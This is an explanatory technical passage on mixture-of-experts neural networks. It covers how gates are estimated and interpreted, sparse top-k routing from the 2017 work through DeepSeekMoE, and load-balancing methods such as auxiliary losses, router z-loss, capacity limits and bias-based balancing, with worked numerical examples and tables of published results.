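| What is being estimated | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture's predicted probabilities | 1/√n | 4 times as much |
| Parameters of a true expert matched by one fitted expert, ordinary case | 1/√n | 4 times as much |
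| Parameters of a true expert shared by several fitted experts, ordinary case | 1/n^¼ | 16 times as much |
| Parameters when a true expert ignores the input | possibly 1/log n | n² cases instead of n |

In the last row, going from 1,000 cases to a million would only halve the error. The first row applies in every case, so a mixture can predict well while its gate coefficients are still far from the true ones. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an interpretation of the gate is reliable. For experts that predict continuous values, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of softmax gates in which estimation also slows substantially as the number of fitted experts grows. They propose transforming the input before it reaches the gate, for instance with a sigmoid, which breaks the link between the two sets of parameters. With this change, surplus experts still slow estimation,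 but only to the 1/n^¼ rate.

The number of experts should therefore be chosen with care. A common criterion, BIC, rewards a high likelihood and penalizes each parameter. In the version that Chamroukhi and Huynh use, the penalty is half of log n for every nonzero coefficient, so with 506 cases an extra coefficient must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3.1 to improve the score. In *Model Selection for Gaussian-gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts Using Dendrograms of Mixing Measures*, Thai, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that such criteria rest on large-sample theory and require fitting many candidate models. They instead fit one model with too many experts, then repeatedly merge the two that are most alike or carry little weight. On synthetic data, this recovered the true number of experts more reliably than BIC and two similar criteria. Their proofs and tests concern gates built from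 Gaussian densities, so the result may not hold for softmax gates.

### A gate for Boston house prices

Chamroukhi and Huynh mainly address gates with too many inputs to interpret. They subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the absolute size of the gate's and the experts' coefficients, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A second penalty, on the squares of the gate's coefficients, helps when inputs are correlated.

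One of their examples uses 506 observations of house values in the Boston suburbs, with 13 inputs scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The model has two experts, with expert 2 as the reference. For an area with average inputs, expert 1 predicts the lower price. The table gives the gate's coefficients for expert 1, along with those from Khalili's earlier penalized method, published in 2010.

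| Gate input | No penalty | Khalili's penalized fit | Chamroukhi and Huynh's penalized fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.17 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Share of land used for non-retail business | 7.74 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Rooms per dwelling | 1.36 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Pupils per teacher | 7.06 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Percentage of "lower status" residents (the data set's term) | 36.27 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| The other nine inputs | −8.34 to 9.39 | 0 | 0 |
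| Mean squared error of the mixture | 0.154 | 0.204 | 0.199 |

A person can read the last column. In an average area, expert 1 has a weight of 0.69. The weight rises to 0.86 if the "lower status" percentage is one standard deviation higher, and falls to 0.44 if it is one lower. Between the average and one standard deviation below it, the weight from the gate without a penalty falls from practically 1 to practically 0, and that gate uses all 13 inputs. The more readable model has an error almost 30 percent higher. However, Chamroukhi and Huynh describe no separate test set for these data, and a model with more free coefficients will nearly always look better on the cases it was fitted to.

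The short list of inputs is less reliable than it looks. Khalili's method kept the number of rooms in the gate, while Chamroukhi and Huynh's dropped it. On artificial data where Chamroukhi and Huynh knew the true gate, their better algorithm correctly identified 95 percent of the nonzero coefficients and 85 percent of the zero ones. Another algorithm for the same penalized likelihood identified only 62 percent of the nonzero ones. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so a true coefficient of 2 was estimated at 1.33 on average. With more than two experts, the size of the penalty also depends on which expert is the reference. Coefficients of 3, 3 and 0 incur twice the absolute-value penalty of 0, 0 and −3, although both describe the same gate. Khalili chose the number of experts without a formal criterion, deciding from a histogram of prices that there were two groups, low and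 high.

An input with a coefficient of zero in the gate can still affect the predicted price through the experts. The number of rooms has a coefficient of zero in the penalized gate but one of the largest coefficients in expert 2, at 0.56. The data set also includes a variable computed from the proportion of Black residents. Its coefficient is zero in the gate but 0.05 in expert 1, so an auditor who checked only the gate would conclude that the model does not use race.

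## Sparse gates, which run only a few experts

The mixtures of the 1990s were dense, so each added expert made the model slower. The mixture was also usually the entire model, with one gate or one tree of gates between the input and the answer. Researchers first stacked several mixture layers in one model, then made the layers sparse a few years later.

### Two stacked gates and a set of shifted digits

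In 2013 David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever built a network with two mixture layers, each with its own experts and gate. An input gets a separate set of gate weights in each layer, so any first-layer expert can be paired with any second-layer expert. Four experts in each layer, for example, would give 16 possible pairs from only eight experts.

They trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after moving each digit to a random position in the image. The experts in the first layer came to specialize by where the digit was, and those in the second by which digit it was. The first result is more surprising, because training rewarded the network only for naming the digit.

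This evidence is unusually clear because the digits were shifted at random. A digit's position was therefore unrelated to its class, so a gate that follows position cannot be following class by accident. Ordinary text doesn't separate factors this way. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had put both factors into the data themselves. On recordings of short speech sounds, they report that the network used the different combinations of experts. This is a weaker finding, because a network can use every combination even if its choices don't follow any pattern a person could name.

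Both layers were still dense. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) credit Eigen's group with making the mixture a component of a deeper network, and note that the group raised the possibility of sparsity only in its conclusion. Eigen's group had also run into collapse, and imposed a hard constraint on the gate early in training to prevent it.

### Noisy top-k gating

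Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, made the gate sparse and put it inside a language model. Their model predates the use of transformers for language modeling. It had a mixture layer between two LSTM layers, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The gate chose experts separately at each position in the text.

For each expert, the gate computes a noisy score:

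Hᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x + zᵢ · log(1 + exp(νᵢ · x))

The first term is the ordinary linear score. In the second, zᵢ is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vector νᵢ is trained like βᵢ and sets how much noise expert i gets for this input. The gate keeps the k highest noisy scores, replaces the rest with minus infinity and applies softmax:

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

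Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the skipped experts have a weight of exactly zero. Without the noise, this is top-k gating with rescaled weights, which gave A and B weights of 0.73 and 0.27 in the earlier example.

The noise helps with load balancing. The number of inputs an expert receives is a whole number, which stays the same under most small changes to the gate and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With noise, each expert has a probability of being among the top k, and this probability changes smoothly as the gate changes. Suppose C has a score of 0 and the noisy scores of A, B and D are 2, 1 and −1. With k = 2, C is selected if its own noisy score exceeds 1. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.69, the probability of this is about 7 percent, and raising C's score to 0.5 increases it to about 24 percent. Adding up these probabilities over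 a batch gives a smooth estimate of C's load, which a balancing loss can adjust.

Shazeer and colleagues start all the vectors βᵢ and νᵢ at zero. Every expert's score is then zero plus noise with a standard deviation of log 2, or about 0.69, so the first choices are random. Training then increases or decreases the noise. As long as noise is present, the same input can go to different experts on two passes, so the input doesn't fully determine the choice.

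### What the gate learns from an expert it skipped

The error in the model's prediction sends gradients only to the experts that ran. The gate's own gradient is just as limited. If A and B are the two chosen experts, the layer's output is y = g_A E_A + g_B E_B, and its derivative with respect to A's score is

∂y/∂s_A = g_A g_B (E_A − E_B)

With weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the factor in front is about 0.2, so training can adjust the gate to move the output towards A's answer or B's. This input gives no information about whether C would have done better than either. Only the balancing loss, or a later input on which C runs, can change C's gate vector.

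With k = 1, the gate could not learn through this formula, because softmax over a single remaining score always gives 1, so its derivative is zero. Shazeer and colleagues therefore specified more than one expert.

### Thousands of experts at a nearly constant cost

A sparse gate reduces arithmetic but makes it harder to do efficiently, because graphics processors work best on large batches and the gate splits each batch among the experts. In tests on a standard collection of news sentences, a batch held about 300,000 words. With 4 of 4,096 experts running on each word, the average expert received 293 words. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches from all their processors and kept a single copy of each expert, so each expert received inputs from the whole cluster. They also sent all the positions in a text through the mixture layer together.

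The larger models used two levels of gates, as Jordan and Jacobs had, but each level was sparse. The top gate picked two groups, and the gate in each of those groups picked two experts, so four experts ran in total.

The table shows perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word (lower is better). A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to guessing among 30 equally likely words. All the models did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per word, 8 to 10 million multiplications and additions. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings and the output layer.

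| Experts | Parameters | Perplexity, 0.8 billion words, ten passes | Perplexity, 100 billion words, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixture layer | 8.4 million | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 256, two levels | 273 million | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| 1,024, two levels | 1.1 billion | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| 4,096, two levels | 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| 16,384, two levels | 17 billion | – | 29.7 |
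| 65,536, two levels | 69 billion | – | 28.9 |
| 131,072, two levels | 138 billion | – | 29.2 |

The two columns come from different test sets, so only the trends within each are comparable. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 experts improved perplexity by 0.5 on the smaller corpus and by 1.8 on the larger one. Extra experts apparently help more when there is more data to learn from. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) supports this, reporting that mixtures overfit more to repeated data. The largest model did slightly worse than the one half its size, possibly because it was too sparse, according to Shazeer and colleagues.

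On the smaller corpus, the model with 4,096 experts ran more slowly than the model in the first row, though both did the same amount of arithmetic. It performed about 0.74 trillion operations per second on each processor, against 1.07 trillion. The best previously published model had reached a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes, and the mixture with 4,096 experts reached 34.1 with 6 percent of the computation per word. But the older model reached 30.6 after a hundred passes. To beat that, Shazeer and colleagues needed a mixture that used nearly as much computation per word as the older model and reached 28.0 after ten passes.

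For translation, the mixtures had up to 2,048 experts in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and up to 2,048 more in the decoder, which writes the translation. They were compared with GNMT, Google's translation system at the time. Quality is measured in BLEU, which scores the overlap with human translations.

| | Mixture, 2,048 experts | GNMT |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 40.56 | 39.22 |
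| English to German | 26.03 | 24.91 |
| Total parameters | 8.7 billion | 278 million |
| Operations per step | 85 million | 214 million |

Extra training by reinforcement learning, which the mixture did not have, raised GNMT's French score to 39.92 and cut the mixture's lead from 1.34 points to 0.64. Shazeer and colleagues also trained one mixture on twelve language pairs. It beat a multilingual GNMT model, also trained on all twelve, on 11 pairs, and beat GNMT models dedicated to a single pair on 8. The exception to the first result was English to Korean, where the mixture scored 1.79 points below the multilingual GNMT. The researchers blame overtraining on the rarer pairs, whose few examples were repeated many times in the training data.

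*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) isolates the effect of adding experts more strictly, by comparing small Greek and English transformers from matched random starting points. Replacing the dense feed-forward networks with 16 routed experts and one shared expert cut the validation loss by 0.082 in Greek and 0.114 in English, with almost no change in active parameters. Doubling the routed experts to 32, with two still running per token, cut it by a further 0.026 and 0.033. The total parameter count rose from 121.5 million in the dense model to 418.9 million with 16 routed experts and 758.8 million with 32. So these gains come from extra capacity, and the experiment doesn't show how a sparse model compares with a dense one of the same total size.

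### Ten phrases for each of three experts

Shazeer and colleagues write that their experts became "highly specialized" by syntax or meaning. Their evidence is a table of phrases from the encoder of the English-to-French model. Expert 381 received words such as "researchers", "innovation" and "scientist". Expert 752 received "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "taken a leading". They say it handles "a" when it introduces the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership. Expert 2004 received words such as "rapidly", "swiftly" and "fastest".

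Each list shows the ten inputs from one training batch with the highest gate weights for that expert, along with the surrounding words. The batch probably held between half a million and a million source words. With four experts per word, each expert would have received one or two thousand words, of which the table shows ten. The paper does not explain why it shows these three experts out of 2,048.

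Even within the top ten, the descriptions fit loosely. Expert 752's list includes "provides a legislative" and "established a reconciliation", which have little to do with importance or leadership. Expert 2004's list includes "static", "recurrent" and "volatile", so a label would have to cover change in general, or the lack of it, and not just speed. Sorting by gate weight also favours words for which the other chosen experts scored low. Because the weight depends on those scores too, a word can top an expert's list even if that expert's own score for it was unremarkable.

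The examples also come from a different gate than noisy top-k gating. During some of the translation experiments, the group's computers ran faster if every expert received exactly the same number of inputs, so this model's gate picked the highest-weighted inputs in the batch for each expert, instead of the highest-scoring experts for each input. Whether a word reached expert 752 therefore depended partly on the other words in the batch. The table is good evidence that a gate can separate uses of "a" by context, but it gives little idea of how many experts had a describable pattern, or of what noisy top-k gating would have produced on the same text.

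### Two experts, then one

Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, moved the sparse layer into a transformer for translation. They replaced every other feed-forward layer with a mixture and sent each token to at most two experts. Each expert had a capacity, the maximum number of tokens it could process from a batch. If both of a token's experts were full, the token skipped the layer, and the residual connection carried its hidden state forward unchanged.

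Even when the second expert had room, the gate ran it only with a probability of twice its rescaled weight, up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, B has a weight of 0.27, so it would run 54 percent of the time. If B did not run, A's weight would stay at 0.73. This gate's recorded choices therefore depend on chance and on how crowded the experts were, as well as on the token's own scores.

Their largest model had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. It trained in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. It had 16 times as many parameters as their 37.5-billion-parameter mixture but took only 3.6 times as much computation to train.

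Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, reduced the number to one expert per token, which the 2017 gate could not have learned from. Their gate applies softmax to all the scores before it chooses, and the layer's output is the chosen expert's output times its weight. If A is chosen from the four experts in the example, its weight is 0.64 instead of 1, and

∂y/∂s_A = g_A (1 − g_A) E_A

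This is about 0.23 times A's output, so a gradient reaches the gate. It even reaches the gate vectors of the skipped experts, because their scores are part of the softmax total. But the gradient only indicates whether A's output should be larger or smaller. It doesn't reflect a comparison between two experts' outputs for the same token, as it does for the gate with two experts.

Fedus and colleagues compared sending each token to one expert with sending it to two, in models with 128 experts in each mixture layer. The capacity factor is the maximum number of tokens an expert may accept, as a multiple of an equal share. Quality is the negative logarithm of perplexity after 100,000 training steps, so values closer to zero are better. The hours show how long training took to reach a quality of −1.50.

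| Capacity factor | Quality, two experts | Quality, one expert | Hours, two experts | Hours, one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.547 | −1.554 | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| 1.25 | −1.559 | −1.553 | 80.7 | 65.0 |
| 1.0 | −1.572 | −1.561 | 80.1 | 62.8 |

Using one expert per token works better than using two when capacity is low, but worse when it is high. Fedus and colleagues consider the low-capacity settings the relevant ones because memory is scarce in very large models. They also warn that the timings depend partly on low-level details of the code. A dense model with the same computation per token as the one-expert version reached only −1.731.

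They also found that the gate was sensitive to numerical precision. Training failed when the entire model used a 16-bit number format, but switching only the gate's calculations to 32 bits fixed this with no loss of speed. The practice continues in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, which describes keeping the gates in high precision.

### Many small experts, and some that always run

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that earlier designs had too few experts, often 8 or 16 per layer. Each expert then has to handle tokens that call for very different knowledge. Several experts also have to learn the same common knowledge, because any of them may need it.

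They address the first problem by splitting every expert into m smaller ones and running m times as many, which leaves the computation unchanged. (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* describes expert size by granularity, which is ¼ when experts are a quarter as wide as the dense network they replace.) To address the second, they set aside some experts as shared experts, and the gate chooses correspondingly fewer.

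Splitting experts into smaller ones greatly increases the number of combinations the gate can choose. The number of ways to pick k experts out of n is n! / (k! (n − k)!), where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Design | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 of 128, as in the Switch comparison | 128 |
| 2 of 8 | 28 |
| 2 of 16 | 120 |
| 7 of 63, plus one shared expert | 553,270,671 |
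| 8 of 64 | 4,426,165,368 |

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a 2-of-8 design with 47 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. Each of its gates has only 28 possible sets of experts, so someone studying a gate can look at examples of them all. If a gate picked 8 of 64 experts, even a log of a million tokens would leave more than 99.9 percent of the possible sets unseen, though a trained gate may use far fewer sets than are possible. Good sets are also harder to find when there are more possible sets, as *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out, and a gate learns little about experts it hasn't tried.

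Dai and colleagues trained five small models on the same 100 billion tokens and measured their loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

| Model | How it assigns tokens | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | no gate | 0.2 billion | 2.060 |
| Hash layer | one expert, fixed by the token's identity | 2.0 billion | 1.932 |
| Switch | one expert, learned gate | 2.0 billion | 1.881 |
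| GShard | two experts, learned gate | 2.0 billion | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 7 of 63 small experts, plus one shared | 2.0 billion | 1.808 |

The hash layer has no learned gate, yet it achieves about 70 percent of Switch's improvement over the dense model. At this size, most of the gain from a mixture that runs one expert per token came from having more parameters, and a smaller part came from learning where to send each token. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a gate has learned a meaningful way to divide tokens among experts. Unlike random assignment, the hash rule always sends a given token to the same expert, which can then learn about that token.

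DeepSeekMoE's advantage over GShard is more informative, because both have the same number of total and active parameters. A GShard model needed experts 1.5 times as large to match it. Splitting experts more finely improved results steadily, up to the 64 experts tested. Adding shared experts beyond the first made little difference. The loss was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. Dai and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of greater specialization, but lower loss doesn't establish that. Their more direct evidence comes from disabling experts.

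They then trained a 16-billion-parameter version in which each token uses 2 shared experts and 6 of 64 routed ones. It roughly matched their dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40 percent of the computation. It did better on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (64.8 against 59.7), but worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects (45.0 against 48.2). They left the first layer dense because the load across experts took especially long to balance there.

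### Current designs

The gate has become simpler than the 2017 version. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard gate in open-weight language models as linear scores followed by top-k selection, with no noise term. In its formulation, the skipped experts' scores have no effect on the output. Switch and DeepSeekMoE apply softmax to all the experts' scores before the selection, so the skipped experts' scores do affect the output, and the chosen experts' raw scores alone are not enough to recalculate their weights.

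The number of experts has meanwhile grown. *Tying the Loop* reports 128 per layer for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, and Kimi K3 has 896. The table lists four designs from 2026 that combine routed experts with one shared expert, including both models in *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Possible sets per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
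|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in *Does the Mixer Matter?* | 16 | 2 | 1 | 120 | 419 million | about 122 million |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 128 | 6 | 1 | 5.4 billion | 31.75 billion | 3.31 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 369 billion | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

In the first three layers of the two DeepSeek models, a hash of the token's vocabulary ID picks the experts. The vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so each of those layers can use at most about 128,000 different sets of experts, which is fewer than the figures for possible sets.

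## Load balancing and other rules for assigning tokens

Sparse gates collapse because of a feedback loop. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If one expert does slightly better early in training, the gate learns to send it more tokens, so it improves faster than the others and receives even more. Shazeer and colleagues saw their gate settle on the same few experts for every input. Idle experts did no harm in the vowel experiments of 1991, but in a language model with 64 experts per layer, they could hold most of the parameters.

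Developers also want balance for speed. They usually spread a layer's experts over many processors, and each step takes as long as the busiest processor needs. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, point out that maximum speed requires much stricter balance than avoiding collapse does. To avoid collapse, each expert needs enough tokens over the whole of training. For maximum speed, the loads must be nearly equal at every step.

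### Losses that penalize uneven use

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training error. The first uses an expert's importance, which is the sum of its gate weights over a batch:

L_importance = w · CV(importance)²

Here w is a constant that the developers choose. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the experts' importances divided by their mean. Suppose there are four experts, a batch has 100 tokens, and each token's weights add up to one. CV² is zero if each expert has an importance of 25, 1.08 if the importances are 70, 10, 10 and 10, and 3 if one expert has all the weight.

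Equal importance does not guarantee equal work. An expert that receives 10 tokens with a weight of 0.9 has an importance of 9, and so does one that receives 30 tokens with a weight of 0.3. The load loss therefore applies the same formula to the number of tokens per expert, using the smooth estimate that noisy gating makes possible:

L_load = w′ · CV(load)²

The Switch model of Fedus and colleagues has a single loss instead:

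L_balance = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, and α sets the strength of the loss. fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax probability over all tokens, including those that go to other experts. If four experts are used equally and every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼, the loss is α × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = α. If every token goes to one expert whose average probability is 0.7, the loss is α × 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8α.

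Since fᵢ is a count, the gradient flows only through Pᵢ. The derivative of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ, so the loss pushes an expert's probability down more strongly when the expert receives a larger share of the tokens. This holds even when the loss is close to α, its value under perfect balance. Suppose four experts have average probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, but the first narrowly wins every token. The loss is only 1.04α, but minimizing it still lowers the first expert's probability and so raises the others'.

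The loss depends only on how many tokens each expert gets, so it can separate similar tokens, which may be one reason many experts handle unrelated material. It also discourages the gate from responding to anything that all hidden states share, since an expert that matched it would attract every token. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still lists this loss as a standard remedy but warns that giving it a high weight can harm the main task.

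### Keeping the scores small

Zoph and colleagues introduced the router z-loss in *ST-MoE* (2022) to keep training numerically stable. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, and squares it:

L_z = average over tokens of (log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))²

Developers multiply this penalty by a small constant and add the result to the training error. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the sum of the exponentials is 11.48, its logarithm is 2.44, and the penalty, which is the square of that logarithm, is about 6. Adding ten to every score leaves the gate weights unchanged but raises the penalty to about 155.

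Large scores cause trouble because computers round them. A common 16-bit format stores numbers between 128 and 256 only to the nearest whole number, so two experts' scores of 128.4 and 128 become equal. Without the rounding, the first expert's weight would be about 1.5 times the second's.

The z-loss is computed separately for each token and doesn't depend on the experts' loads, so it isn't a balancing rule. It does affect how evenly the gate weights the experts for each token. When the logarithm is positive, the gradient lowers the highest score most, which makes the weights more even.

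### When an expert is full

A loss only encourages balance, so some designs, such as GShard and Switch, also limit how many tokens each expert can process. With a batch of eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.5, an equal share is two tokens, so each expert can process at most three. If five tokens score highest for expert A, it processes three and the other two skip the layer.

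A would process either of those two tokens, with exactly the same hidden state, in a batch where fewer other tokens went to A. Under a capacity limit, a log must therefore record both which expert the gate chose and whether that expert processed the token.

Capacity limits also changed which balancing settings worked best in Falke and colleagues' experiments. As they tightened the limit, the experts became less specialized, and the lowest loss came from strong balancing over very few texts. They explain that only such local balancing keeps tokens from being dropped, and that dropping tokens did more harm than specialization did good. Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, avoid the problem by not dropping any tokens.

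### Steering the choice with a bias

A balancing loss changes the gate's parameters for reasons unrelated to predicting text. To avoid this, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each expert a bias bᵢ that affects only its selection. The gate picks the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but an expert's weight still comes from sᵢ alone. In their main experiments, sᵢ is the score after a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1. After each batch, the training program updates every bias:

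bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

An overloaded expert's bias falls by a step u, and an underloaded expert's bias rises by u. A step of 0.001 worked best. With 0.0001, the loads took too long to even out, and with 0.01, the biases fluctuated late in training.

Suppose two experts compete for one place. The first has a score of 0.50 and a bias of −0.03, and the second has a score of 0.48 and a bias of 0. The totals are 0.47 and 0.48, so the gate selects the second expert despite its lower score. If the bias changes by 0.001 per batch, the first expert has been overloaded in 30 more batches than it has been underloaded. The second expert processes this token because too many earlier tokens went to the first.

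The gate weight does not reflect this, because it is computed from the score of 0.48. Anyone who recalculates the gate's choices from the scores alone will get some of them wrong. The biases stay in the finished model as constants, so anyone with its parameters can read them.

Wang and colleagues compared the bias with a balancing loss in models that choose 6 of 64 routed experts. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the mean, averaged over layers.

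| Model and gate | Balancing method | Perplexity | Excess load of busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, sigmoid | Loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion parameters, sigmoid | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters, sigmoid | Loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, sigmoid | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |
| 1 billion parameters, softmax | Loss | 9.604 | 94% |
| 1 billion parameters, softmax | Bias | 9.599 | 3% |

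The bias balanced the loads far better than the loss did, but it improved perplexity by less than one percent, and hardly at all with softmax. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the loss with a bias, because Wang and colleagues define the loss over a single sequence of text, while the bias responds to loads over a whole batch.

DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024), which has 671 billion parameters, combines the bias with a very weak balancing loss that prevents extreme imbalance within one sequence. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore corrects the claim that the model has no balancing loss. The survey also describes how the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, balanced processors separately from experts. If two experts share a processor, it is equally busy whether they receive 30 and 10 tokens or 20 each.

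### Balancing within one text or across many

Training programs divide each batch into micro-batches, which often hold only a few sequences, all from one source. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open-source training code computed the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

Local balancing can penalize a division of labor between experts that global balancing allows. For example, if there are two experts and two micro-batches, one of code and one of literature, the gate might send all the code to expert A and all the literature to expert B, each with a probability of 1. Within each micro-batch, one expert processes every token, so the loss is 2α. Over both micro-batches together, each expert processes half the tokens, so the loss is α, the value for perfectly even use.

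Qiu and colleagues had the processors share their token counts so they could compute the loss over larger groups. This adds little communication, because each processor sends one number per expert. When the hardware could not process a whole batch at once, they added up the counts in a buffer. They used softmax gates with the loss and sigmoid gates with the bias.

| Model size | Training tokens | Balancing method | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
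|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 41.30 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | Bias | 512 | 8.080 | 42.74 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | Loss | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | Loss | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 |
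| 43 billion | 120 billion | Loss | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.30 |

When both had the same scope, the loss did slightly better than the bias, so some of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found may have come from the wider scope.

A larger group contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of the whole batch that was the same size as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 when balancing over the full batch and 8.167 with ordinary micro-batches, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain. Weakening the local loss instead helped little, with the best of three strengths reaching 8.154.

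The number of sequences used for balancing mattered most early in training. In a 100,000-step run, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over 2 sequences and 7.199 with balancing over 512. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, just over half of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing becoming mostly fixed early on.

Global balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8 percent, mainly because loads were less even within each step. Adding a very weak local loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and barely affected quality.

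Global balancing also produced clearer differences in how often experts ran on different domains. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics with global balancing, while none exceeded 0.15 on mathematics or code with local balancing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialization mainly by these frequencies, without more rigorous tests.

### A testbed with a reference gate

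Researchers usually cannot check whether a gate chose correctly, because nobody knows which expert should process a given token. Falke and colleagues built a setting where they could at least define a good division of tokens among experts. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had one layer with 32 experts, four of which ran per token, so every language could have four experts to itself.

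Falke and colleagues designed a reference gate that reserves four experts for each language. Sending every token to its language's experts worked badly because digits, punctuation and many names occur in all the languages. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token without context. They applied the reference rule only to the half of the tokens that the classifier labeled most confidently, and let the gate learn where to send the rest. This gave a lower loss than any fully learned gate they tested.

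They then scored learned gates on two measures. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. It counts only the tokens that the classifier matched to one language. An expert that gets all eight languages equally scores 0.125, and one that gets only Thai scores 1. Expert utilization adds up each expert's share of the tokens, counting at most 1/32 per expert. It is 1 when all experts get equal shares and 0.125 when four experts split all the tokens.

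Falke and colleagues trained models in 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences balanced together, from 1 to 64. When each sequence was balanced separately, weaker balancing raised purity but steadily lowered utilization. Models could score well on both when more sequences were balanced together. The methods, including the loss and the bias, gave similar results when the number of sequences was large.

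The design favors this result because the eight languages are equally common, so a gate that separates them perfectly also balances the experts perfectly over a large batch. In ordinary data, subjects such as law and code may occur in very different amounts. However, Falke and colleagues found the same pattern with seven languages and with 40 experts. High purity is also easy to achieve here, because a token's script often reveals its language. A gate could score well by recognizing Thai letters, without responding to context or subject.

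On the testbed, models with a higher combined score for purity and utilization tended to have lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, a public mixture of ordinary training data, the score's correlation with loss on that data was only −0.28. They attribute the weaker correlation to noise in the loss of small models. Another possible explanation is that the settings that best separate languages are not the best for ordinary text.

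Larger models provide stronger evidence for the effect of scope. Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All had a utilization of about 0.96, and loss fell as scope grew, most on scientific papers and mathematics. This is consistent with experts specializing more as scope grows, but they could not measure purity in these models because that requires knowing the tokens' domains.

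### Rules without an ordinary top-k choice

Some designs need no balancing loss because they change how tokens and experts are matched. BASE, a method from 2021, gives every expert the same number of tokens and looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose experts A and B must take one token each. The first token scores 5 for A and 4 for B, and the second scores 3 for A and 0 for B. Sending the first token to A and the second to B gives a total of 5, while the reverse gives 7. So BASE sends the first token to B, even though that token scores higher for A than for B, and higher for A than the second token does. Sinkhorn routing, which Falke and colleagues describe as a more efficient alternative, repeatedly rescales the table of scores until the experts' shares are about equal.

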